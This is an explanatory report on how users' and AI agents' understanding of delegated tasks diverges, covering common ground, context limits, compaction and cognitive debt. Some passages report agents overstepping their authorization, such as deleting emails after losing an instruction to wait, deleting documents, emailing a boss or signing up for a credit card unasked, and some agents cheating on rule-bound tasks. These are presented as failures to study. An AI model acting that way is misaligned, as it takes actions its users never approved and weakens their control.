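# How mental models diverge between humans and AI agents, and how communication fails as a result

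## What it means for two mental models to diverge

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a code runner, a browser or a file system. The user is the person who delegates the work to the agent and is responsible for the result. The agent makes many choices on its own between the request and the result. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the way people delegate: a request as short as "fix a piece of code" leaves the agent to interpret the task, choose the actions and decide how to report them. The user sees few of these choices, and the agent has only what the user thought to write down, so the two can end up with different pictures of the same job. Researchers on reasoning, teamwork and conversation have studied such differences between people for decades,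 and most of the vocabulary for human–agent work comes from their research.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to clean up a shop's customer list overnight so that each customer gets one statement. Records 17 and 58 share an email address. The user thinks they are one customer entered twice and expects the agent to merge them. During the night the agent finds that the tax numbers differ, so it keeps both records and adds a note linking them. In the morning the user finds two records where they expected one.

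### Mental models in people and in agents

Kenneth Craik wrote about the mind's "small-scale models" of reality in 1943, and the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird popularized the term "mental model" with his 1983 book *Mental Models*. According to *What are mental models?*, a page on the theory's website, people reason by building simulations of situations. Each model represents a single possibility and keeps only the relevant structure, as a stick figure leaves out the fingers. A deduction is valid if its conclusion holds in every model of the premises.

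Donald Norman, who studied how people use machines, had a looser notion of a mental model. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), he held that people who deal with a device form internal models of it and of themselves, which they use to explain and predict what happens. He watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators and found that their models were incomplete and unstable, and that they mixed up similar devices. The models worked despite being inaccurate. For example, people pressed the CLEAR key several times on calculators that didn't need it, because following one rule for every calculator took less thought than remembering which ones did.

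*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022) reviews the literature and concludes that people use mental models to describe, explain and predict. In delegated work, people also use them to make decisions, such as whether to approve a merge. In this report, a mental model is an internal representation that a person or AI agent uses to explain, predict and decide.

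Whether an AI agent has a mental model depends on how strictly the term is defined. Johnson-Laird's school would say no. *What are mental models?* excludes network representations because they cannot represent negation or disjunction, nobody can scan them for new inferences, and their structure is typically fixed in advance, while people keep building and abandoning models. The claim about negation is hard to reconcile with language models that write working programs using "not" and "or". But these objections concern the format of a representation, so they don't rule out a looser use of the term.

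Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) explain that more modest use in a footnote to *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*. When they write that an agent "understands" some part of the work, they mean the representations it maintains and the actions it produces in relation to the team's context, not anything like human subjective comprehension. In this operational sense, an agent's mental model is the information it holds and acts on: the request, the files it has read, the output of its commands, and its own notes. To find out whether the agent's model includes the differing tax numbers, one checks whether they appear in its working record and then whether it merged the records. These checks can give different answers, because a fact may be in the working record but have no effect on the agent's action. In that case, it is at best half true that the agent's model includes the fact.

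A user's mental model is not much easier to inspect than an agent's. Norman distinguished a person's mental model from a researcher's model of it. Andrews and colleagues add that researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, and that their questions may draw a person's attention to something new. So any claim that two mental models differ is an inference from talk, records and behaviour.

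### Models of the task and models of the partner

In delegated work, the user and the agent each hold two models. A task model is what a party takes to be true of the work: its goal, current state, constraints and the decisions already made. A partner model is what a party believes the other knows, intends and can do. (For an agent, "believes" means only what it holds and acts on.) Research on human teams similarly distinguishes knowledge of the task from knowledge of the team.

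People's models of a partner shape their behaviour before any work begins. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write specifications for a long piece of work twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. Participants gave the colleague a "compass", meaning high-level intent and room to explore, but not the AI, because they thought that current AI struggles to infer intent, set priorities and use judgement. The study was small and the briefs were hypothetical, so it cannot show whether that belief is right, but it does show that the belief alone changes what people tell an agent.

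A wrong partner model can also do direct damage. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, describes a programmer who lists private files in .gitignore, which tells the version-control program Git what to leave out. The programmer assumes that a coding agent cannot read those files either, but it can, so sensitive data may go to an outside company.

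### Three things to diverge about

The simplest kind of divergence is about the *state of the work*, when one party learns of a change or a new fact and the other keeps working from the old picture. *Are you with me?* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) studied this between people. Twenty pairs played a search game in which a "Spotter" held written descriptions of the targets but had limited sight, while a "Photographer" had strong binoculars but no descriptions. Analysis of their dialogue over four eight-minute levels found 1,447 discrepancies, or about eighteen per pair per level. The largest share were omissions, where one partner's model lacks something the other believes. Contradictions came next, and plainly false beliefs were rare.

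The proportions are only a rough guide, because the game gave each partner half of the information, which more or less guarantees omissions, and a language model did the labelling. But in delegated work, too, each side has information the other lacks, and the customer records are an example of how an omission can turn into a contradiction. The user's model lacks the tax numbers, so it has one customer where the agent's has two.

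Two mental models can agree on all the facts and still diverge about the goal. Suppose the user knows about the tax numbers but counts a household as one customer, while the agent counts each tax number as a customer. Both would describe records 17 and 58 identically and still disagree about how many statements to send. The ambiguity can also lie between people. Lindley and colleagues followed a small scientific team whose agent asked its members structured questions before starting work, and on one occasion three members gave three different answers to the same question.

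A user and an agent can diverge in their partner models, the models they hold of each other. The user may think the agent compares only email addresses, and so mistake the two surviving records for an oversight. The agent may leave the tax numbers out of its report because nothing in its record shows that the user doesn't know about them. These errors are about the other party rather than the customers, but either could lead the user to undo correct work.

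These kinds of divergence often occur together. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical shopping agent that buys what looks like an overpriced widget. The agent has information that the cheaper model is incompatible with the user's needs, which the user does not know. But the agent has also failed to consider the user's budget. The user's objection to the purchase is therefore partly mistaken and partly right, and an apology or an explanation alone would address only part of it.

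### Common ground, and how people build it

People who work together catch most differences between their mental models through habits they barely notice. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls the shared part of their models common ground, which consists of mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Having the same information is not enough to make it mutual. If the user and the agent both have the tax numbers but neither has any sign that the other does, the numbers are not yet common ground.

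Grounding is the process of adding to common ground. In Clark and Brennan's model, every contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person presents an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of understanding it. That evidence may be a nod, an "uh huh", a fitting next turn, or unbroken attention. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks whether Barbara and her husband have a car, Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and only then does Barbara answer no. On this account, Alan had uttered a question at first but had not yet succeeded in asking it. Similarly, an agent's overnight report is only a presentation until the user gives some evidence of having understood it.

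*The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) applies the idea to machines with the story of Don, who wants to copy two files into a shared directory called "public" but has forgotten to create it. The system writes the first file under the name "public", then overwrites it with the second, and answers each command with a bare prompt. Both commands are legal, so the system reports no error. Don thinks "public" is a directory when it is a file, and only Don is in a position to notice the mismatch. Brennan recommends positive evidence, meaning feedback that shows how the system interpreted a command as well as whether it failed. A prompt such as "Overwrite file: public?" would give Don two clues, the words "overwrite" and "file", if Don reads it before typing yes.

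Brennan calls the result "shared context" and, in a footnote, reserves "common ground" for human beings, who can be mutually aware that they share knowledge. Bansal and colleagues nevertheless apply "common ground" to people and agents, and credit Brennan for this sense of the term. They mean operational alignment, for instance on the current state of the world or on likely outcomes, and say they are not suggesting that agents understand as humans do. Their wider usage is convenient, and it does little harm as long as "mutual" is also defined operationally, to mean that the agent's record shows the user has confirmed the point and the agent acts accordingly.

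### Which differences matter

Delegating is useful largely because the agent knows things the user doesn't, so a difference between their mental models is not a problem in itself. Clark and Brennan argue that partners in conversation aim for understanding only "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Lindley and colleagues argue that teams can coordinate with models that overlap only in part. They distinguish productive difference, where participants know or believe different things and can still coordinate, from harmful misalignment, where the differences imply incompatible expectations about actions that depend on both participants. Repair is worth the effort mainly at what they call consequential moments, when someone is about to act on a representation whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread.

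The user's and the agent's models diverge when a difference between them would change what either one expects, approves or does. The test is to imagine supplying the missing information and see whether any of these would change. If the agent went through the shop's list in order of postcode, telling the user would change nothing. But if the user learned that the tax numbers of 17 and 58 differ, they would see that the merge they expected would be a mistake, and the link would look right. The postcode order could matter in other circumstances. If the agent had stopped halfway, the user would need to know the order because it would determine which customers still had duplicate records.

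Mittal and colleagues also define an agentic delegation failure by the user's expectations: it occurs when an agent departs from how the user expected it to carry out the task. They exclude failures due purely to limited ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, so an agent can fail at a task without any divergence. It can also finish the task and still diverge badly. Mittal and colleagues cite Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often regret delegating when an agent oversteps its authorization, even if they rate the output a success.

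Although the definition is built on expectations, a divergence can count even when the user doesn't notice it, because the test asks what *would* change if the user knew. Whether the user feels surprised is a poor guide, because the 73 experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed rated the most severe failures as also the hardest to notice.

### What an agent must be able to answer

Transparency is the user's ability to find out and understand what the agent has done, is doing and will do, and why. A complete log provides very little transparency if the user cannot follow it. Bansal and colleagues pair transparency with control and break the communication problem into twelve questions, five of which concern what the agent has to convey to the user. The table quotes these five.

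| Question | Illustration in Bansal and colleagues | For records 17 and 58 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can the agent do? | A system that can sometimes browse the web plots simulated data, because its code tool has no internet access | Can it read tax numbers as well as email addresses? |
| What is the agent about to do? | An agent clearing storage deletes project documents without asking | Will it merge the records or link them? |
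| What is the agent currently doing? | An agent planning a holiday emails the user's boss to ask for a raise | Has it reached this pair yet? |
| Were there any side effects or changes to the environment? | An agent booking a flight also signs the user up for a credit card | Did it alter anything else in the list? |
| Was the goal achieved? | An agent delivers a 100-page literature survey that takes considerable effort to verify | Will each customer get one statement? |

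The list draws on the researchers' experience of building agents and on earlier literature, and most of the illustrations are hypothetical. It covers what users need to know but doesn't measure how often agents fail to tell them, and Bansal and colleagues do not claim that it is exhaustive. Three further questions concern what the user needs to tell the agent, including what it should achieve, what preferences it should respect, and what it should do differently next time. The remaining four apply in both directions, and one of them, about the right level of detail, limits all the rest. In one example, a social-media agent reports every draft and schedule change, and its user overlooks the one notice that mattered, about a post moved to coincide with a sensitive industry event.

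Bansal and colleagues discuss explanations of plans and results, but none of the five questions in the table is a *why* question. This is a serious gap in the customer records example. Suppose the agent answers all five truthfully: it can compare and link records, it will link these two, it is doing so, it has changed nothing else, and each customer will get one statement. The user still sees two records with the same email address and no explanation, and may well merge them by hand.

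## How much an agent can hold about a task, and what it lacks

An agent can work from more text during one task than a person can. For example, an agent that works through a customer list overnight reads every record in it, which the user has probably never done. In this sense, agents can maintain larger mental models than people. The claim is weaker if "larger" also means better connected, or includes knowledge that nobody has written down.

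### Where an agent's model is kept

Most of an agent's mental model at any moment is in its context window, the text that a language model can take into account at one time. Developers count this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The window holds the developer's instructions, the request, the opened files, the command output and the language model's earlier replies. At each step, the language model can use only this text and what it learned in training.

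The largest context windows now hold about a million tokens. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* lists a million for Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other recent models, and 200,000 for older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, but OpenAI caps input at 922,000 because the window must also hold the reply. Google allows 1,048,576 tokens of input to its Gemini 3.x models. According to AI Toolbox, a third-party site, Gemini 4 has the same window, but people who use the Gemini app without a paid plan get only 32,000 tokens.

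A long job can overflow even a million-token context window, so agents also write things down. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework whose memory consists of ordinary text files. Some files hold the agent's instructions and a profile of its user, and OpenClaw inserts these into the context on every turn. Others hold long-term notes and a daily log. The agent can search its memory files by meaning and bring passages back into the window, which is a form of retrieval. When the window is about to fill, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

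An agent can also delegate parts of the work to sub-agents, each a model instance with its own context window. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* describes a model that works on tasks for days and delegates like this. Ten sub-agents with million-token windows could hold ten million tokens in total, but each could hold only a tenth of that. The coordinating agent has their reports and any files it opens. So a group of agents can have more information than any one of them acts on, and their mental models can diverge from one another's as well as from the user's.

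### Fifty hours of reading

People can keep far less in mind at once. In 2001, the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed the experiments and estimated that people can hold about four items in working memory, the information they keep active while thinking. An item can be a familiar phrase or a known pattern of chess pieces, so an expert fits more into four items than a novice does.

Anthropic likens the context window to "working memory", and Google Cloud's *Long context* likens it to short-term memory. Comparing a million tokens with the four items a person can hold in working memory is misleading, because people at work also rely on long-term memory, notes and the files themselves. It is fairer to ask how long a person would need to take in the same text.

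A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, using the ratio of about 1.33 tokens per word in *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026). That is roughly one and a third times the length of *War and Peace*. Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis of reading studies, so reading a million tokens would take about 52.5 hours.

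Changing the inputs shifts the estimated reading time only a little. It is about 48.5 hours for GPT-6 Astra's input limit of 922,000 tokens, and about 48 hours for a full million tokens at the 260 words a minute that Brysbaert found for fiction. The ratio of tokens to words also varies with the text and with the software that splits it. The kind of text matters more, because an agent's window is rarely full of prose. Google Cloud equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines of code, and few people can read code at 238 words a minute and understand it. But a person would skim much of a command log. Fifty hours is therefore a rough figure for prose, too low for code that someone has to understand and too high for text that someone can skim.

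A user cannot keep up with the agent's model of a task by reading everything in its context window. By a rough estimate, reading one full window would take more than a working week, and the agent could fill several more in that time.

### How accuracy falls as the window fills

A model may not use all the text in its context window. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect called context rot. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines the "effective context window" as the length beyond which the loss of quality becomes unacceptable, and says this is often far below the hard limit.

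The fall can begin early. *General Decision Models* (2026) compares Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, with the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. All three got worse as texts grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and they made least use of evidence near the middle. On LongBench, another test, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% on texts of around 20,000, which would take up only 2% of a million-token window. (Longer examples may also be harder for other reasons, so length may not explain the whole drop.)

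Agents have the same trouble with their own history. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, cites a 2025 study of web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer interaction, even though the information they needed was still in their context window. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models with million-token windows also degrade on BEAM, a set of 2,000 questions about 100 very long conversations.

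Newer models do much better, however. On a test that hides eight target passages in a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, according to Anthropic results relayed by Unblocked, a software vendor. Anthropic reports that its later Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens on long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes.

Length may not be the only cause of the failures, or even the main one. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Shubhra Mittal (2026) gave nine models the same chains of operations in three forms: one instruction per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, and all the instructions in one prompt. With the shortened history, success fell faster as the chains grew, though it should have helped if length were the problem. This suggests that the number of dependent steps matters more. But the tasks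 were synthetic, and the models were mostly small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

Belcak and colleagues found that stronger models can work well with a short history. They capped the context of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol at 8,000 to 48,000 tokens on six sets of long tasks, and accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points. In the most extreme version, the agent took one action, updated a written summary of its progress, and started again with only the task and the summary. GPT 5.6 Sol solved 82.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, this way, compared with 84.4% with its full history. These results probably differ from Mittal's partly because the models are much stronger. The models also wrote their own summaries and could reopen files.

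In those one-action runs, the largest context in a typical task was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens, which would take 22 to 28 minutes to read by the same calculation as before. At each step, the agents needed to have only a small part of the material in context, and the rest could stay on disk. The size of a million-token window is therefore a poor measure of the mental model an agent is acting on. A user could read the whole working state at any one step, but the agent would have replaced it by the next.

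### What compaction loses

Compaction replaces an agent's full working record with a shorter summary when the context window fills. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI all have a language model write the summary once the record passes a set length. Gemini CLI is the only agent in the study that checks the summary.

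In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how much the timing of compaction matters on tasks that run for hours, such as replicating a research paper. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, scored about the same whether compaction came at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the paper-replication task when compaction came early.

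The summaries left out task rules, and the scores did not measure this. One set of tasks asked agents to rebuild an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new program from the old one. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Agents could reopen their code after compaction, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a rule left out of one rarely reappeared later. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. These omissions do not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

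Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions, where a language model identified 269 constraints that users had set. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Their explanation is that an agent can recover what to build from the files it has made, while the other two kinds of constraint often aren't recorded anywhere else.

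In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a message prompted it to continue without authorizing any deletion, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had lost the instruction. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the lost instruction doesn't explain all of them.

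Across all of Wang and colleagues' tests, an average of only 17% of such instructions survived, compared with 81% in the real coding sessions. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap. They mostly used smaller open-weight models and placed a single instruction at the start of 100,000 tokens of mostly unrelated text. When they cut the text to 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% in one of their scenarios. Retention also exceeded 90% when a separate step copied the user's constraints from the conversation and attached them to the summary.

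When an agent loses an instruction to wait, its model of the state of the work diverges from the user's, because the user still believes the instruction applies.

### A connected picture or a pile of facts

An agent could also have all the facts in its window and fail to connect them. Tests suggest that finding facts is now easier than connecting them. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) notes that frontier models have largely saturated RULER, a long-text test that mostly involves finding planted items, but not OOLONG. Salle and colleagues say that the answer in one version of OOLONG depends on almost every line of the input. They cite a GPT-5 agent with compaction that scored 70.5 on a web-research test and 0.1 on this version. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the summaries produced by compaction are poorly suited to questions about every line, so the result is weak evidence of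 what newer models can do with the full text.

Sapunov (2026), in *Theory of Code Space*, tested more directly whether an agent forms a connected picture of a program. The test generates small programs of 27 to 30 modules and gives an agent 20 actions to explore each one, such as opening a file or searching. After every three actions, the agent must write out a map showing which modules depend on which, in what way, and what rules the design follows. Sapunov scored the final maps from 0 to 1, rewarding agents for finding true links and not inventing false ones.

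GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, at 0.68, compared with 0.58 for a simple script that read the configuration files and then followed the import statements. The language models also found kinds of links that the scripts missed, but no model found more than 18% of the places where one module calls another at runtime. One model kept its map intact from one check to the next, while a larger model from the same family lost components it had already found.

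Sapunov calls the results preliminary because they come from one run, one prompt and one style of program. The agents opened only about half of the files, and a correct link in the wrong format received no credit. A model's written map may also differ from its internal representation, so a component that disappears from the map could simply have gone unreported. No human programmers took the test, so the results don't show whether a person limited to 20 actions would do better. People's mental models are messy too, as Norman found with users of pocket calculators.

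The test adapts an earlier one, Theory of Space, in which models explored a grid world. According to Sapunov, those models had trouble revising their maps after the world changed. This failure would matter in long delegated work, where an agent may read a file early and act on it hours later.

### What the user knows and the agent doesn't

Suppose the shop's customer list has a column called "region" that contains the names of salespeople, because years ago the software had no spare field for them. The user knows this but has never written it down. An agent that reads every record will find what look like errors, and may well "correct" them. A larger context window would not help, because the reason for the names isn't in any of the text.

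People usually pick up such reasons on the job. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) points out that new programmers learn how a codebase fits together over weeks, by reading code and talking to colleagues, and claims that a coding agent cannot do this. That claim is a little too strong, because an agent with access to a chat channel can ask, as the one that Lindley and colleagues studied did. But the agent has to recognize that there is something to ask about, and nothing in the "region" column marks it as a special case. Any answer also has to be in the agent's notes to last through the next few compactions.

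Developers try to fill the gap with files written for agents, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which describe where things are in a project. These files change what agents do, but they can be wrong from the start or go stale as the project changes. They also contain only what somebody thought to write. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes a bug without understanding that the fix must be backward compatible, meaning that whatever relied on the old version must still work. Someone who has been through a bad upgrade may find that requirement too obvious to mention. A user can interrupt the agent to state the requirement, but only after noticing that the agent has missed it.

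An agent may know just as little about the user. In OpenClaw, it starts with a one-time dialogue in which it records basic information about them. A colleague of five years, by contrast, knows which deadlines are real and which customers the user would never risk annoying. Training gives an agent broad general knowledge, up to April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but very little about a particular shop.

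The claim about larger mental models therefore holds for an agent's explicit working set, which is the text it can draw on for one task. This can be far more than a person could read in the same time. But each model still includes things the other lacks. For example, only the agent's model includes the differing tax numbers of records 17 and 58, and only the user's includes the meaning of the "region" column.

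## How the user and the agent drift apart as work proceeds

Some differences between the user's mental model and the agent's exist before work begins, such as what each takes the "region" column to mean. Others build up as the agent works, until the two compare their understanding.

### One night with the customer list

In the invented shop, the drift begins with the instruction. The user asked for one statement per customer but didn't define "customer" because it hadn't occurred to them that the meaning could be unclear. The agent needs a definition to start, so it treats each tax number as a separate customer and interprets every record that way from then on.

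As the agent works, it learns things that the sleeping user does not see. Besides records 17 and 58, it finds a few other pairs that share an email address but have different tax numbers, and some records with no tax number. Each discovery changes the agent's task model, while the user's stays as it was at bedtime.

The new facts require small decisions. The agent compares postal addresses when a tax number is missing, and keeps the newer phone number when two merged records have different ones. A careful person would make many of these choices without telling anyone, and a user who got a message about each would soon stop reading them. But later choices depend on earlier ones. Once the agent decides that a shared address means a shared customer, it merges other records on that basis, and by morning two lodgers in one house may be recorded as one customer and get a single statement.

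The shop's list is short, but in software projects the work piles up faster than anyone can read it. A participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, described finding 10,000 or 20,000 lines of code. At the rates used earlier, 20,000 lines would take about 21 hours to read, even at the speed of ordinary prose. Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi, argues in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that people's slowness used to limit how many small mistakes they could put into a program in a day, and that a group of agents has no such limit.

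So the user reads a summary instead, "merged 212 duplicates, linked 9 pairs", and learns what happened to the list but not why the agent treated nine pairs differently. The user would need those reasons to notice the misunderstanding about customers, but they are the easiest part to cut because the summary reads well without them. The agent may also lose the reasons at the next compaction.

The user's understanding of the task also changes in the meantime. Suppose the accountant calls that evening and suggests sending each household one joint statement. The user likes the idea but doesn't tell the agent, perhaps because it feels like a separate matter. When the user writes "send the statements" the next day, they mean one per household, but the agent is still working by tax number.

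The agent may change as well. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that developers update models, rewrite standing instructions and add tools, and that stored memories can alter what an agent prioritizes. An agent may therefore treat the same request differently from one month to the next, sometimes without the user's knowledge. Lou and colleagues argue that when one partner's plans and objectives keep shifting, updating each other can widen the gap between partners, whereas theories of human teamwork generally assume it brings them closer. Their paper is a theoretical commentary and reports no experiment. Suppose, though, that the user reads the summary in the morning and replies "looks good". The agent now has what looks like approval for its definition of a customer, and the user doesn't know they gave it.

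### A toy calculation

A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how quickly unshared decisions can add up.

Suppose an agent makes 30 decisions an hour and reports six of them, and the user takes in three. After four hours, the user is unaware of 108 decisions. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance, independent for each decision, that knowing about it would have changed how the user worded their next instruction. The chance that at least one of the 108 would have done so is 1 − 0.99^108, or about 66%. It is about 24% after one hour and 89% after eight.

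Better selection of what to report would reduce the risk more than closer attention or fuller reporting. A user who takes in all six reported decisions lowers the risk only from 66% to 62%. If the agent reports everything and the user still absorbs half, the risk falls to 45%, though few people would absorb 15 decisions an hour for long. If the agent instead reported the six decisions that mattered most, and each of the other 24 had only a 0.2% chance of bearing on the next instruction, a user who took in all six would face a risk of about 17%.

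The result depends heavily on the 1% figure, which is a guess. At 0.1%, the 66% would fall to about 10%. The calculation also treats the decisions as independent, while real decisions are linked. For example, a single choice about what counts as a customer can settle two hundred merges. This clustering makes it more likely that nothing goes wrong, and increases the damage when something does. The relevant decisions also differ in seriousness. An outdated phone number is a nuisance, but a wrong merge could send one person's statement to another.

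Other omissions make the estimate too pessimistic. The agent may reverse some of its decisions later, the user can check the list, and a sensible user can guess much of what a sensible agent would do. But the calculation counts only what the agent knows and the user doesn't, so it leaves out the accountant's phone call.

### Drift in two working teams

Lindley and colleagues studied a scientific team whose agent asked its members questions, as well as two settings in which people and agents worked from shared records for months. One of these was a machine-learning research team. Seven of its members took part in a workshop and individual interviews between February and June 2026, and the team later answered a survey about the findings.

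The team planned by the quarter, worked in two-week sprints and met weekly in smaller groups. Between meetings, members thought they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas of the priorities, the next steps or what would count as success. These differences often went unnoticed until the next meeting. The team recorded its decisions in slide decks, but only the people who had been in the room remembered the trade-offs and the rejected options.

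Some team members used coding agents much more than others. The team's impression was that agents increased the volume of output, which widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood. Nobody measured this gap. Much of the drift also had ordinary causes, such as notes scattered across chat channels, slides and code repositories. The case is better evidence that agents speed up an existing problem than that they create a new one.

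The other setting was the researchers' own. From March to October 2026 they kept their goals, specifications, meeting transcripts and agent instructions in one shared repository, which they called the Assembly, so that people and agents could work from the same material. Agents looked at the goals and specifications first, but the goal files often stayed the same while the team's ideas developed in meetings and drafting. Some of the newer thinking was in the 186 meeting transcripts, and some was in conversations with agents that never reached the repository. The recorded intent could therefore be "stale, fragmented, and even plural", as Lindley and colleagues put it. The team had conventions for marking passages that an agent had written, but no working method for repairing stale goals.

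Here the agents could read the goal, which was stored where everyone had agreed to put it, but they had no sign of whether it still held. Lindley and colleagues give the example of files they wrote to prepare for a meeting with an engineering colleague. The goal in those files was a sound basis for work during the preparation, but it was likely to be only a historical record soon after the meeting, even if nobody edited the files. An agent that opened them a month later could easily take the goal for a current instruction.

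Lindley and colleagues derive a four-stage cycle from these cases: build, act, drift and rebuild. The parties first build enough common ground for the next step, though they need not agree fully. They then act, which changes the situation. Their interpretations drift apart as a result, which is sometimes useful, as when people with different expertise notice different things. They then rebuild a basis for the next step, as the machine-learning team did at its meetings. The stages can overlap, and small repairs happen all the time.

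The cycle explains why a thorough briefing at the start of a long task is not enough. In the shop, even a perfect definition of "customer" would not have covered the records without tax numbers, which were discovered only because the agent had started work. Users cannot work out from the cycle how long they can safely leave an agent before rebuilding, and Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge when drift has become harmful. They offer the cases as illustrations and have not yet tested the framework on new ones.

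### Which differences persist

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz studied pairs of people playing a search game, which gives some evidence about which discrepancies people clear up by themselves. Each pair played several levels, so the researchers could see how each type of discrepancy changed over time.

Omissions were the most common type of discrepancy and showed the steadiest pattern across levels. Contradictions were more erratic. Many pairs had far fewer of them by the last level, while others had as many as before or more. One pair started with many discrepancies, had far fewer on the third level, and had more again on the fourth. Its contradictions fell between the first level and the last, but omissions were its most common problem throughout.

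Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest that habits of sharing information resist change once a team has formed them. Another, simpler reason may be that an omission gives neither partner a reason to ask. If one partner believes that the water tower is on the left and the other is looking at it on the right, they will probably discover the contradiction sooner or later as they talk. Most of the 27 unshared decisions an hour in the toy calculation would be omissions.

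Each level had a new setting, so the game shows that a pair's tendency to leave things out persisted, but not how long any single gap lasted. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz also inferred omissions by comparing what players said with what their roles implied they should know, so a player who knew something but never mentioned it could be counted as lacking it. They found a correlation of 0.56 between each pair's total discrepancies on the fourth level and a prediction from the first three, but they warn that it may only reflect the fact that some pairs always have more discrepancies than others (the totals ranged from 44 to 176). The partners also talked to each other throughout, whereas a user who hears from an agent every few hours has far fewer chances to notice a contradiction.

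### Cognitive debt

Over weeks or months, the details a user misses can add up to a general loss of understanding. Programmers have long spoken of technical debt, the shortcuts in a program that make it harder to change later. In a blog post, the software-engineering researcher Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) contrasted it with cognitive debt, which builds up in developers' minds. Even if agents write clear code, the people responsible for it may no longer know what the program should do, how it carries out their intentions, or how to change it.

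Storey takes the idea from the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued that a program includes both its source code and a theory, in its developers' minds, of what it does and why. Storey's main example is a team of students on an entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, they could not make a simple change without breaking something else. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This is one anecdote, which Storey presents as a story about speed without saying how much of the code came from AI.

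Willison had a similar experience with agents. He had been asking for entire new features without reviewing the code, which worked surprisingly well until he got lost in his own projects and could no longer decide confidently what to do next. He does not think this always matters. If a feature fetches some data and displays it, a user can try it and make a good guess at how it works. The debt becomes a problem when nobody understands the core of the product.

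In a second post, on 18 February, Storey (2026) defined cognitive debt more precisely as the gap between a system's evolving structure and a team's shared understanding of how and why it works and can be changed. Michael Würsch and other readers had objected that it is just poor engineering, which clear specifications, strict reviews and good documentation would prevent. Storey agrees in principle but replies that AI has changed the incentives. Adding structure now takes so little effort that even a disciplined team has to deliberately hold back so that its understanding can keep up. The reply is plausible, and in making it Storey concedes that the debt comes from the pace of work rather than from anything peculiar to AI.

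Researchers do not yet use the term "cognitive debt" consistently. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) describes the research as fragmented and notes that recent work tends to use "comprehension debt" for the individual's loss and "cognitive debt" for the group's. Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) adds another category, intent debt, for reasons that have gone missing. In this report, cognitive debt is the loss of a person's or team's working understanding of something they own, because agents build it faster than they can follow it.

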